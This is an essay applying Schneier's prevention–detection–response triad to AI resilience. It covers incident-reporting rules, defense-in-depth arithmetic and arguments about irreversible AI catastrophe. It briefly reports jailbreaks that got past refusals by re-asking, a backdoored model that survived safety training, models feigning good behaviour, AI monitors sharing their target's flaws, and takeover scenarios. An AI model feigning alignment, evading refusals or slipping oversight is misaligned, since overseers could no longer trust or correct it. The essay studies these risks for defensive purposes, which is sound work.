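# Schneier's triad of prevention, detection and response, applied to AI resilience

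## Schneier's argument that prevention is not enough

In security, prevention means the measures that stop a harm from starting, such as locks, passwords and encryption. Detection means noticing that prevention has failed or is failing. Response is whatever people do next to stop the harm, limit it, repair it or learn from it. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Secrets and Lies* (2000) and *Beyond Fear* (2003) that no preventive measure is perfect, so anyone who relies on prevention alone will eventually lose. He says the three must work together as one system, which he calls a triad. He often calls prevention "protection".

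Schneier was concerned with burglars, card thieves and hackers. People who work on AI safety have since argued along the same lines that developers will not prevent every AI failure, so somebody has to be ready to notice failures and deal with them. Critics answer that some AI failures might be impossible to undo, in which case a response would come too late. How well Schneier's argument applies to AI depends on what he claimed, which is narrower than some of his slogans.

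### Computer security in the 1990s

Schneier began as a believer in prevention. He worked for the US Department of Defense until 1991 and then wrote *Applied Cryptography* (1993), which became a classic guide to codes and ciphers. Encryption is an almost purely preventive measure, since it scrambles a message so that nobody without the key can read it. Through the 1990s he campaigned against government attempts to restrict it. The journalist Charles Mann recounts in *Homeland Insecurity* (2002) that Schneier and his allies expected strong encryption to guarantee privacy for good. They won the legal fight in 1999, but secrets kept leaking because attackers found ways to get them without breaking the encryption. Mann gives the example of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected gambling boss in New Jersey who had encrypted an incriminating file. FBI agents installed a keystroke logger on his computer,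 captured the passphrase when he typed it, and used it to open the file.

The security industry of the time sold almost only prevention. Vendors said that encryption prevents eavesdropping and that firewalls, the filters between a private network and the internet, prevent intrusion. In his *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space* (2001), Schneier compared companies shopping for "a device that prevents hacking" with someone shopping for a device that prevents murder. In *The Future of Incident Response* (2014), he called the 1990s "the era of protection". By his account, the industry turned to detection around 2000 and to response only in the 2010s.

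In *A Personal Message from the Author*, Schneier describes starting *Secrets and Lies* in 1997, getting two-thirds of the way through, and realizing that he had given the reader no hope because he had none to give. He hid the manuscript for over a year. In April 1999 he had what he calls an epiphany. He realized that security was about managing risk, that detection and response mattered as much as prevention, and that the aim was to shrink the "window of exposure". That same year he turned his cryptography consultancy into Counterpane Internet Security, a company whose staff watched customers' networks for intruders.

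### From flawed software to the need for response

Schneier's core argument, in chapter 24 of *Secrets and Lies*, starts from the premise that complex systems always have flaws and that nobody can find and fix them all. The book's best evidence is the buffer overflow, an error in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess spills into neighboring memory, sometimes carrying an attacker's instructions. Specialists had discussed the problem since the 1960s and the Morris worm exploited it in 1988, yet in 1998 it still accounted for over two-thirds of the advisories from CERT, a center that publishes warnings about software vulnerabilities. Flaws can also remain exploitable for years after a fix is available. Microsoft issued a patch for one hole in its web server software in July 1998 and repeated the warning a year later, but in early 2000 thieves were still using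 that hole to steal thousands of credit card numbers.

A defender has to think of every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Schneier calls this "the position of the interior", a phrase he borrows from Clausewitz. The attacker can also wait for a mistake, since a working system has to run every day. If both premises hold, someone will eventually get into almost any system worth the trouble.

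Prevention therefore does less than its vendors claimed. At best, Schneier writes, "all prevention buys you is time", and in practice attackers often bypass it, as the FBI did with Scarfo's encryption. A brick through the window defeats any door lock, and Schneier argues that alarms and police are the main reason burglars don't rob more houses.

Detection requires labor. Schneier told the senators about a break-in that Microsoft discovered in October 2000. The intruder had entered weeks earlier and might have viewed or even altered source code. Administrators noticed only when twenty new accounts appeared on a server. They then used the audit logs, the records that firewalls and servers keep automatically, to work out how he had got in. Schneier thinks someone reading those logs live could have repelled him at the point of entry. Nobody can check that, but the logs did contain traces of the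 break-in, and no one was reading them at the time.

Detection also involves more than noticing an attack. *Secrets and Lies* takes four steps from military practice: perceive that an attack is under way, locate it, identify the attacker, and assess what he can do and how he works. If three servers crash at once, the cause may be an attack, a software fault or a coincidence. Each step is harder than the one before it, and Schneier wrote that most network administrators never learned that they were under attack.

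Once an attack is detected, someone has to respond. A burglar alarm that nobody answers is no better than no alarm. Some responses are easy, such as canceling a stolen phone-card number. Others require hard decisions made quickly. Shutting down a shop's server after a break-in, for example, might cost $10 million an hour. Sometimes there is no good option. After somebody broke the security of a French banking smart card in 2000, the operators could either turn the system off or live with the problem. Schneier argues that designers who spend all their time on prevention forget to plan for its failure.

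Schneier still takes barriers seriously. The same chapter recommends defense in depth, which means arranging several safeguards so that the failure of one does not mean total failure. The arrangement matters more than the number. Two firewalls in a row add depth because an attacker has to get through both, though the gain shrinks if a single flaw opens both of them. Placing them at separate entrances to a network adds no depth, because the attacker can pick the weaker one.

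### The safe and the time inequality

Schneier's favorite illustration is the burglary safe, which is rated in minutes. A TL-30 safe should hold off an expert with tools for 30 minutes, and a TRTL-60 safe should hold off an expert with tools and a cutting torch for 60. He told the senators that a safe is worthless if no alarm sounds and no guards come running within that time.

Another security writer, Winn Schwartau, put this reasoning into algebra. He presented his formulas in *Time-based security explained* (1998) and then in a book, *Time Based Security*, with a chapter called "The PDR Security Formula". The central condition is:

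P > D + R

Protection time (P) is how long the barrier holds. Detection time (D) runs from the start of the attack until the defenders notice it, and reaction time (R) runs from then until somebody stops the attacker. The defense works if P is greater than D + R.

Suppose a shop keeps its cash in a TL-30 safe. A vibration sensor detects the drilling after 1 minute, and guards arrive 12 minutes later. D + R is 13 minutes and P is 30, so the guards catch the burglar with 17 minutes to spare. If the shop instead relies on a watchman who passes once an hour, a burglar who starts just after he passes has up to 60 minutes before anyone notices, plus 12 before the guards arrive. D + R is then 72 minutes, and the safe has been open for 42 of them. Restoring the sensor would prevent the theft, but buying a safe that lasts 60 minutes would not, because the guards could still take 72 minutes to arrive.

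Schwartau's own examples set P at zero. In an article for *Cyber Defense Magazine*, he describes a jewelry store whose plate-glass window breaks with one hammer blow. The alarm trips within a second, and the robbers count on two minutes before the police arrive. With P at zero the inequality cannot hold, and D + R measures the exposure, which here is 121 seconds. He treats computer networks the same way, because nobody knows how long a firewall will withstand a new kind of attack. He allows 10 seconds for detection, 2 minutes to notify someone, 5 minutes for that person to get to where he can act, and 2 minutes for the repair, which gives the intruder 9 minutes and 10 seconds. These assumptions are generous, since Schwartau notes that notification alone can take as long as 64 hours.

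Setting P to zero is a cautious accounting rule and does not show that firewalls do nothing. It does expose a weakness in the analogy, because safe makers can estimate P, if only roughly, while software has no estimates even that good. Matt Blaze's *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) explains that safe ratings come from laboratory tests that make generous assumptions about the burglar. A safe that the US government rates at zero minutes against forced attack may take an hour or longer to open in the field, while a tool that the testers did not know about could cut a rated time substantially. The inequality is still a sound way to think about a defense, though it is poorly suited to calculation outside a few physical cases.

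It also assumes that defenders can detect the attack at all. In *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier gives eavesdropping on a radio signal as an exception. The eavesdropper leaves no trace, so defenders cannot respond and the encryption "has to work perfectly". In Schwartau's terms, D has no upper limit, so no finite P is large enough. Schneier regards such cases as isolated, though in *Beyond Fear* he adds others in which catching the culprit afterwards is a poor substitute for stopping him.

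### Brittle and resilient systems

*Beyond Fear*, which Schneier wrote after the attacks of September 11, 2001, extends the argument from computers to security in general. Much of the book is about how systems fail. A single broken part can bring down a brittle system, while a resilient system absorbs the failure, keeps working and recovers. Schneier ranks resilience above every other security property.

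Mann saw a brittle system fail at the Seattle–Tacoma airport a couple of months after the attacks. Someone ran through a metal detector and disappeared onto the subway between the terminals. The authorities quickly worked out that he was a concession-stand worker, but they still had to empty every terminal and screen everybody again, including passengers already in their seats. Flights ran late across the country. Schneier told Mann by phone that the trouble with airport security is that it "fails badly". One remedy was a button near the x-ray machines to stop the subway. The man could still have run through the detector, but the button would have limited the disruption to one terminal.

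Schneier worries for the same reason about measures that look very strong. A bank can replace a stolen credit card number, but a person whose thumbprint opens their bank account, medical records and car can't replace the print if a thief copies it.

Detection can also fail badly, as an example from Mann shows. A maker of face-recognition software claimed that its matches were wrong only 0.68 percent of the time. About 25 million passengers used Boston's Logan Airport in 2001, so at that rate the software would have flagged 170,000 innocent people, or nearly 500 a day. Guards would soon ignore the alarms. An alarm is only as useful as the response that people can sustain, which is the point of Schneier's chapter "Detection is useless without response".

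In that chapter he distinguishes five kinds of response:

- Reaction goes against the attacker, as when guards seize a burglar.
- Mitigation protects the thing under attack and limits the damage. Sprinklers do this, and so does canceling a stolen card.
- Recovery rebuilds afterwards, for instance from a backup copy of a hard drive.
- Forensics establishes what happened and who did it, and gathers evidence.
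- Counterattack goes after the attacker in turn. Schneier's example in *Secrets and Lies* is the Pinkerton detective agency, which found it too expensive to put a guard on every train and hunted down the train robbers instead.

Different parts of a response can conflict, and recovery and forensics almost always do. After a break-in, the people who run a server want to wipe it and get back to work, but investigators want it left untouched because wiping it destroys the evidence of how the intruder got in. Wiping it first may bring the server back online with the same vulnerability, while investigating first keeps the business closed for longer. Schneier offers no general rule for choosing between them.

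### Why he thinks response needs people

By 2014, companies had begun to buy tools and services for incident response (IR), the organized work of preparing for, detecting, containing and recovering from a security failure. In an essay that year, Schneier wrote that "you can't automate IR". He argued that protection is nearly all technology, detection needs people, process and technology in roughly equal parts, and response depends mostly on people. His reasons were that networks, attacks, organizations and regulations differ, and that political and economic considerations often matter more than technical ones.

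Schneier organizes the work around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force strategist John Boyd devised for fighter combat. Whoever gets through the loop faster has the advantage. The orient step best shows why Schneier wants humans in the loop. To understand odd traffic on a network, a team may need to know that the company is planning layoffs or has just given a new partner access. In the decide step, somebody must know who has the authority to take a system down, reach that person quickly, and be able to defend the decision later in court.

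These reasons support a weaker claim than the slogan, namely that people should make the judgments that depend on context. Machines could still do much of the rest. Schneier asks for better tools at all four stages, and some of the responses he describes elsewhere, such as a sprinkler system, are automatic. Relying on people is also in tension with the time inequality, because waiting for an executive to decide makes R longer, and if an attack is fast enough, even a wise decision will come after the damage. Schneier accepted this drawback in 2014, based on his view of what software could do then.

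### How far the argument goes

Schneier considers prevention insufficient but not useless, though some of his statements could suggest otherwise. In *Secrets and Lies* he writes, "Detection is much more important than prevention." His magazine piece *Walls Don't Work in Cyberspace* (2003) calls prevention "the least effective solution", but the sentence just before that describes the internet's reliance on prevention as "not bad, but it's incomplete". In *The Process of Security* (2000) he writes that security processes do not replace security products, and eight of the twelve practices he recommends there are listed under prevention. By 2014 he was complaining that companies spent too little on protection as well as on detection.

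A long record of broken software supports Schneier's claim that prevention is never perfect. There is much less support for his second claim, which he made to the Senate without qualification, that detection and response give better value than more prevention. He argues for it by analogy: no bank drops its alarm because it has a good vault, and no museum fires its night watchman because it has good locks. The analogies are fair, but they come without cost figures, and they describe institutions that already have good preventive measures, so an institution without them might do better to start with prevention.

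Schneier has never claimed that the triad was a deep discovery. In a 2015 foreword to *Secrets and Lies*, he calls chapter 24 the most important part of the book but grants that its point "might seem like a trivial observation", obvious even when the book came out to anyone who looked at security outside computing. He says it was new to an industry that equated security with protection. Specialists already had the categories, and Schwartau's paper came out two years before *Secrets and Lies*. In a favorable review of *Beyond Fear* on Schneier's own website, the reviewer calls preventive and detective controls part of a "classic matrix" and doubts that professionals will find anything new in the book.

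Schneier also had a commercial interest in this argument. He told the senators that his company, Counterpane, provided burglar alarm services for computer networks, and chapter 24 ends by urging companies to outsource their monitoring and naming Counterpane as a firm that does it. According to his 2015 author biography, he later became chief technology officer of Resilient Systems, which made a tool for incident response. These interests are a reason for caution about his claims that monitoring beats further prevention on cost and that outsourcing is the only workable way to get monitoring, though they have no bearing on whether software has flaws. He gave no figures for either claim, and both favored his business.

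## The case for adding detection and response to AI safety

AI developers already do a good deal of prevention. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what models produce, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The case for adding detection and response is that these measures will sometimes fail, that some harms start outside any developer's control, and that society has done little to prepare for either. Hardly anyone who writes about AI resilience wants developers to drop the preventive measures.

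### Why safeguards on the model are not enough

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made this case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), when they had seen no sustained discussion of "AI resilience" in print. They separate measures that change AI itself (which systems companies build, who can get them, and what the systems will do) from adaptation, which takes the available AI as given and changes other things so that the AI does less harm.

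Their running example is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal its files. Suppose the company makes weapons. It can avoid the attack by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to recognize such emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by keeping false documents on its servers, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files gets misleading information. The weapons maker can do all of this without help from the model's developer.

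Bernardi and colleagues think safeguards on AI models are unreliable. Some developers release models without them. Small teams can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model if they have its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights sometimes leak, as when those of Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after Meta began giving them to researchers on request. Users can also get around many safeguards with cleverly written prompts.

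Prevention gets harder as costs fall. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to keep a given ability from spreading would have to supervise more and more developers, and perhaps someday private individuals. This fits Schneier's remark that prevention buys time.

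Developers also can't foresee everything people will do with a released model. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, lists ways a model can gain abilities without any change to the model itself. Users can let it compute for longer, connect it to tools and other models, or combine it with data the developer never had. In the fall of 2025, for instance, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Tests before release can miss abilities that appear only once somebody builds such a system.

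There is less evidence for the claim that most effort still goes into prevention. Bernardi and colleagues say that work on advanced AI concentrates on modifying capabilities, but they give no figures. Goemans and colleagues say that developers' risk frameworks focus on the period before release, though they note that norms for monitoring after release are emerging. Neither group argues for less prevention, and Bernardi and colleagues write that they worry readers will think they do.

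### Resilience in two reports from 2026

Two international documents have since taken up the idea. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define resilience as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" harm from AI. This is broader than Schneier's sense of the word, because resisting harm includes preventing it. They describe resilience as a further, societal layer of defense in depth for when technical safeguards fail or harm arises from how AI systems interact with their surroundings. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it is better evidence that experts take the idea seriously than that they endorse any particular measure.

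The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds societal resilience to the three areas of safety research in the 2025 edition, which were assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It does so because, in its words, "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient", which is very close to Schneier's own wording. The contributors expect the most capable AI systems to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. They want companies and governments to prepare for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats, and to share incident reports as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. As one example of a working response, they cite Anthropic, which in September 2025 detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models.

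Their main evidence for adding detection and response is that misuse and malfunctions are growing. This support is weaker than it might seem, because they also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that market incentives were not enough to make developers use them. Those incidents are a reason to enforce prevention as well as to supplement it. Still, somebody has to deal with the results when developers skip known precautions. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall once the weights are released. The Consensus puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

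Both documents, by Bengio and colleagues, acknowledge that little is known about what works. The International Report calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested" and draws its examples from threats that did not involve AI. The Singapore Consensus concedes that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents and that organizations often fail to put known response measures in place.

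### Inside a company

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, shows how a developer can apply the triad. The company assesses each model, adds safeguards, and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable. It also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan for incidents that these steps fail to prevent.

OpenAI says it might learn of an incident through automated monitoring, employee concerns, user complaints, a call from a regulator or the press, or its own review of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know. Response teams look for the root cause, assess the extent of the damage, and contain it. Afterwards the company fixes the underlying problem, may write up the lessons, and checks whether it has to tell the authorities.

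This covers detection and most of Schneier's kinds of response. But the framework's section on incidents gives no target times for detecting or containing them, so an outsider cannot tell whether the response would be fast enough to satisfy Schwartau's time inequality. The section also doesn't name anyone with the authority to take a model offline, which was one of the things Schneier thought a team must settle beforehand.

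### Reporting duties in law

California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to report serious failures. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill mainly concerns catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

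Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), distinguishes this duty from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, provides the details. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission issued a reporting form in November 2025 that follows the Code. The table combines California's deadlines with those in the Code, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

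| What has happened | Rule | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | SB 53 | 24 hours |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | EU Code | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including model weights leaving the company | EU Code | 5 days |
| A person's death | EU Code | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | EU Code | 15 days |
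| Any other critical safety incident | SB 53 | 15 days |

All these periods run from when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, so a developer doesn't have to report what it hasn't noticed. The Code partly fixes this. Its signatories undertake to check police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies where they can report problems.

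The deadlines are also too long for reports to help stop a fast attack, but reports can warn others and help them learn. The Code is better designed for learning, since its reports must include the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. Under the Code, companies must also update an unresolved case every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In California, reports must include little more than the date, a "short and plain statement", the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

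California's reports are also exempt from public records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, though CalMatters (2025) notes that companies may have trade secrets removed first. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, using only anonymized and aggregated information. This is much less sharing than when aircraft makers pool their accident data. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences, if any, a report will have.

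### In society

The International Report's main biological example is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences before producing it. In the triad, this is prevention by the DNA supplier instead of the AI developer. It works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if the customer used none. If a dangerous pathogen gets out anyway, early-detection networks can identify it, health authorities can trace contacts and impose quarantines, and doctors can use stockpiled vaccines and antibiotics.

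Writers on AI resilience use "resilience" for two kinds of measures. Some act after a harm has begun, and Schneier's argument for detection and response directly supports these. Others act before any harm begins, but outside the model. The case for these rests on defense in depth, so doubts about whether anyone could respond to an AI catastrophe in time don't weaken it.

Cyber defense is the more mature field. Organizations require a second proof of identity at login, divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't reach the rest, and keep offline backups to rebuild from. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which hunts for unknown software flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But attackers can use such tools too. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software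 by over 1,000 percent. Whether finding more flaws makes people safer depends on how quickly they can install the fixes.

Preparing one system may not help much if another fails. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. Such dependencies also make a country's resilience hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure Australia's. It found room for improvement in the country's medical stockpiles and its screening of chemical and biological purchases, but had no standard for judging whether the country was adequately prepared.

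Funding for AI resilience is uneven. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for safeguarding societal systems, while the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a set of causes that includes AI resilience. In the International Report, Bengio and colleagues still judge known resilience spending to be small compared with overall investment in AI. That comparison doesn't show how resilience spending compares with spending on prevention.

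### Where the structure comes from

Writers on AI reach conclusions similar to Schneier's, but they mostly cite other people. Bernardi and colleagues don't cite him. They compare their main distinction to the one in climate policy between cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer world, and they draw part of their account of avoidance from military writing on deterrence. Their closest link to computer security is their citation of a 2023 paper by Shaun Ee on adapting cybersecurity frameworks to AI. They don't use Schneier's three parts either, since their scheme has no separate stage for detection and lists intrusion detection under avoidance.

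In its section on incident response, the Singapore Consensus cites Bernardi and colleagues and the International Report, not Schneier. The International Report's chapter on resilience draws on research into disasters, climate, health and business. One of its diagrams shows resilience-building as an OODA loop, the cycle around which Schneier organized incident response in 2014, but credits a different author. OpenAI says it was influenced by the management standard ISO 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a proposal by the evaluation group METR. The steps in its incident plan also look much like general security practice. NIST's 2012 guide to computer security incidents, for example, runs from preparation through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review.

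The resemblance to Schneier therefore mostly reflects several fields arriving at similar advice. Their agreement lends the advice some support, although most of those fields had long records of past failures to learn from, and AI safety has a short one.

### How much protection extra layers add

Defense in depth is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10 percent of attacks, and suppose they fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next. The share of attacks that beat all three is

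0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed. Now add a common-cause failure, a single flaw that defeats several safeguards at once. Say it opens all three layers in 5 percent of attacks and that they work as before in the other 95 percent. The share that gets through is

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095, or about 5.1 percent.

That is about 510 successful attacks instead of 10, nearly all of them through the shared flaw. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this, because each layer would now miss 14.5 percent of attacks, and a developer who multiplied the three miss rates as if they were independent would expect only 0.3 percent of attacks to succeed.

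A fourth layer with the same flaw barely helps, leaving the total at 5.0 percent. A fourth layer that also misses 10 percent, but independently of the flaw and the other layers, cuts the total to 0.5 percent. The value of a new safeguard depends heavily on whether it fails for the same reasons as the old ones.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects alignment techniques, the methods for getting AI systems to behave as intended. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest are training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. One is that a model learns early in training to feign good behavior, and another is that judging an answer is no easier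 than producing it. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were also the most expensive, so competing companies have little reason to adopt them.

Two researchers made these judgments in an analysis they call exploratory, and they did not measure any failure rates. They cite a 2024 experiment that fits the pattern, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a hidden behavior in a model, set to appear only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The behavior could survive training on human ratings, fine-tuning on good examples and training against adversarial prompts, even when these were combined.

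This may be the best argument for adding detection and response. A bank's fraud team or a hospital's offline backup has little in common with model training, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. Monitoring inside an AI company is less clearly independent, because developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. The Singapore Consensus points out that nobody has verified that these overseers are aligned. A monitor trained by the same process as the model it watches may have the same flaw. If it does, it is like the fourth layer in the calculation above, which leaves the total at 5.0 percent.

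## The case that prevention must carry the irreversible risks

Schneier's triad works if somebody survives the failure, notices it in time, and can still stop or repair the damage. Most burglaries meet these conditions. A shopkeeper who finds his safe empty can call the police, claim on his insurance and buy a better safe. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to respond. Critics conclude that detection and response are worthless against such harms, so society must rely entirely on prevention.

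### Risks that allow no trial and error

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk endurable if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, while genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning it would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. In one of his examples, somebody asks a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to solve a math problem, and it kills that person by turning the whole solar system into a calculating device.

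People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car crashes by living through many of them. Bostrom argues that existential risks offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so a reactive approach is "unworkable". He describes that approach as seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from experience, which is close to a definition of detection and response. He calls instead for foresight and a willingness to make sacrifices for decisive preventive action.

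He also thinks that attackers may get their tools well before defenders do. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. If someone did the same with a human virus, vaccination, a standard response, might fail.

### One attempt at superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply this reasoning to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In a TED talk, Yudkowsky said he expects that researchers could solve the problem with unlimited time and retries, but that they won't get the retries because a failure would kill everyone who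 might have learned from it. He had already written in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

If he is right, detection would fail along with recovery. He expects a smarter system to find a way to kill people quickly and reliably, without a drawn-out war in which they could fight back. In Schwartau's terms, detection time plus response time (D + R) would be longer than any protection time (P) that people could arrange.

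One objection is that developers get many attempts with weaker systems first, and can learn from failures that hurt few people. Yudkowsky replies that an idea that worked on those systems may fail once the AI is smarter than its makers. Developers do learn from weaker models, but they can't be sure that the lessons carry over to an AI smarter than they are until they build one. A reviewer for Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven, because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman one. These are good reasons to doubt that the disaster is likely, but not to think that anyone could respond to it afterwards.

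On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Soares argued for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. He also used analogies from computer security, Schneier's field, to argue that alignment is nearly impossible at present. Schneier's first premise, that complex systems always have flaws, strengthens the objection. If a single failure would be terminal, better safeguards may only delay that failure, and the only preventive measure left is not to build the system.

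### Schneier's own exceptions

Schneier saw that detection and response have limits. In *Beyond Fear* he discusses auditing, which means checking records afterwards for signs of an attack. Auditing is cheap and suits fraud, since a bank that finds a false transaction can often reverse it, but it doesn't suit murder, because catching the killer doesn't bring back the victim. The prospect of getting caught may deter some murderers, but in those cases auditing is working as prevention.

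His other exception is the secret ballot. After the 2000 US presidential election, Schneier disagreed with people who argued that if companies could secure online shopping, officials could secure online voting. Online commerce relies on auditing. A customer can check a bill and dispute a charge, but nobody can check a secret vote against the person who cast it. If a hacker claims to have changed the result, officials may have no way to prove him wrong. They could recover by holding the election again, which isn't possible after a murder, but they can't detect whether they need to.

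### What a response is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of losing 100, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Halving the chance saves 0.5. A response that detects 80 percent of cases and recovers 90 percent of the loss in each saves

1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

If prevention and response cost the same, response is the better buy, as Schneier told the senators. But if the loss is irreversible, the share that response can recover falls from 0.9 to 0.

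| Measure | Saved if the loss is recoverable | Saved if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detect 80 percent, recover 90 percent | 0.72 | 0 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Most technologies risk both recoverable and unrecoverable losses. Halving the chance of every loss saves more than the response once about 31 percent of the expected loss is unrecoverable. Even an unlikely catastrophe can make up that share if it is large enough. Adding a 1-in-10,000 chance of an unrecoverable loss of 10,000 to the example doubles the total expected loss to 2. Halving both chances then saves 1, while the response still saves only 0.72.

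The zero in the table applies only when the response comes after the loss is complete. Some irreversible harms happen slowly enough for people to interrupt them. *Beyond Fear* describes the Iroquois Theater in Chicago, whose owners advertised it as "absolutely fireproof" and didn't install sprinklers because it had a curtain that would drop between the stage and the audience. In 1903 a backdrop caught fire, the curtain snagged on a stage light, and about 600 people died behind doors that were locked or opened only with a small lever. Sprinklers and working exits would probably have prevented many of those deaths after the fire began. The objection therefore applies in full only to irreversible harms that are too fast or too well hidden for anyone to stop midway.

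### Model weights that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and AI developers already do it routinely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button". A license can forbid misuse, but the developer can rarely enforce it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that developers who publish a model's weights give up the ability to monitor for misuse, improve safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Publishing therefore ends most of the developer's own detection and response, so the decision whether to publish is its last real chance to control the model. The safeguards trained into the model don't make up for this. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some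 of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Releasing an open model is irreversible, but the resulting harms may be reversible. A company can still detect an attack that uses the model and restore its files from a backup, though it has to keep doing so for as long as the model is useful to attackers.

Holding a model back delays this exposure until someone else publishes a comparable one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, attackers could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from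 the Chinese company Z.ai. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. But Z.ai has acknowledged that it can't control what people do with the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested older open models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. So a company that withholds a model with strong hacking skills typically delays the open release of similar skills by roughly half a year, and the exact delay depends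 on its competitors.

A delay of six and a half months helps only if defenders use it to fix their software. An organization that needs nine months would still be exposed for two and a half. Some take much longer, like the owners of the unpatched Microsoft servers in *Secrets and Lies*. Publishing a fix can also help attackers. One study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

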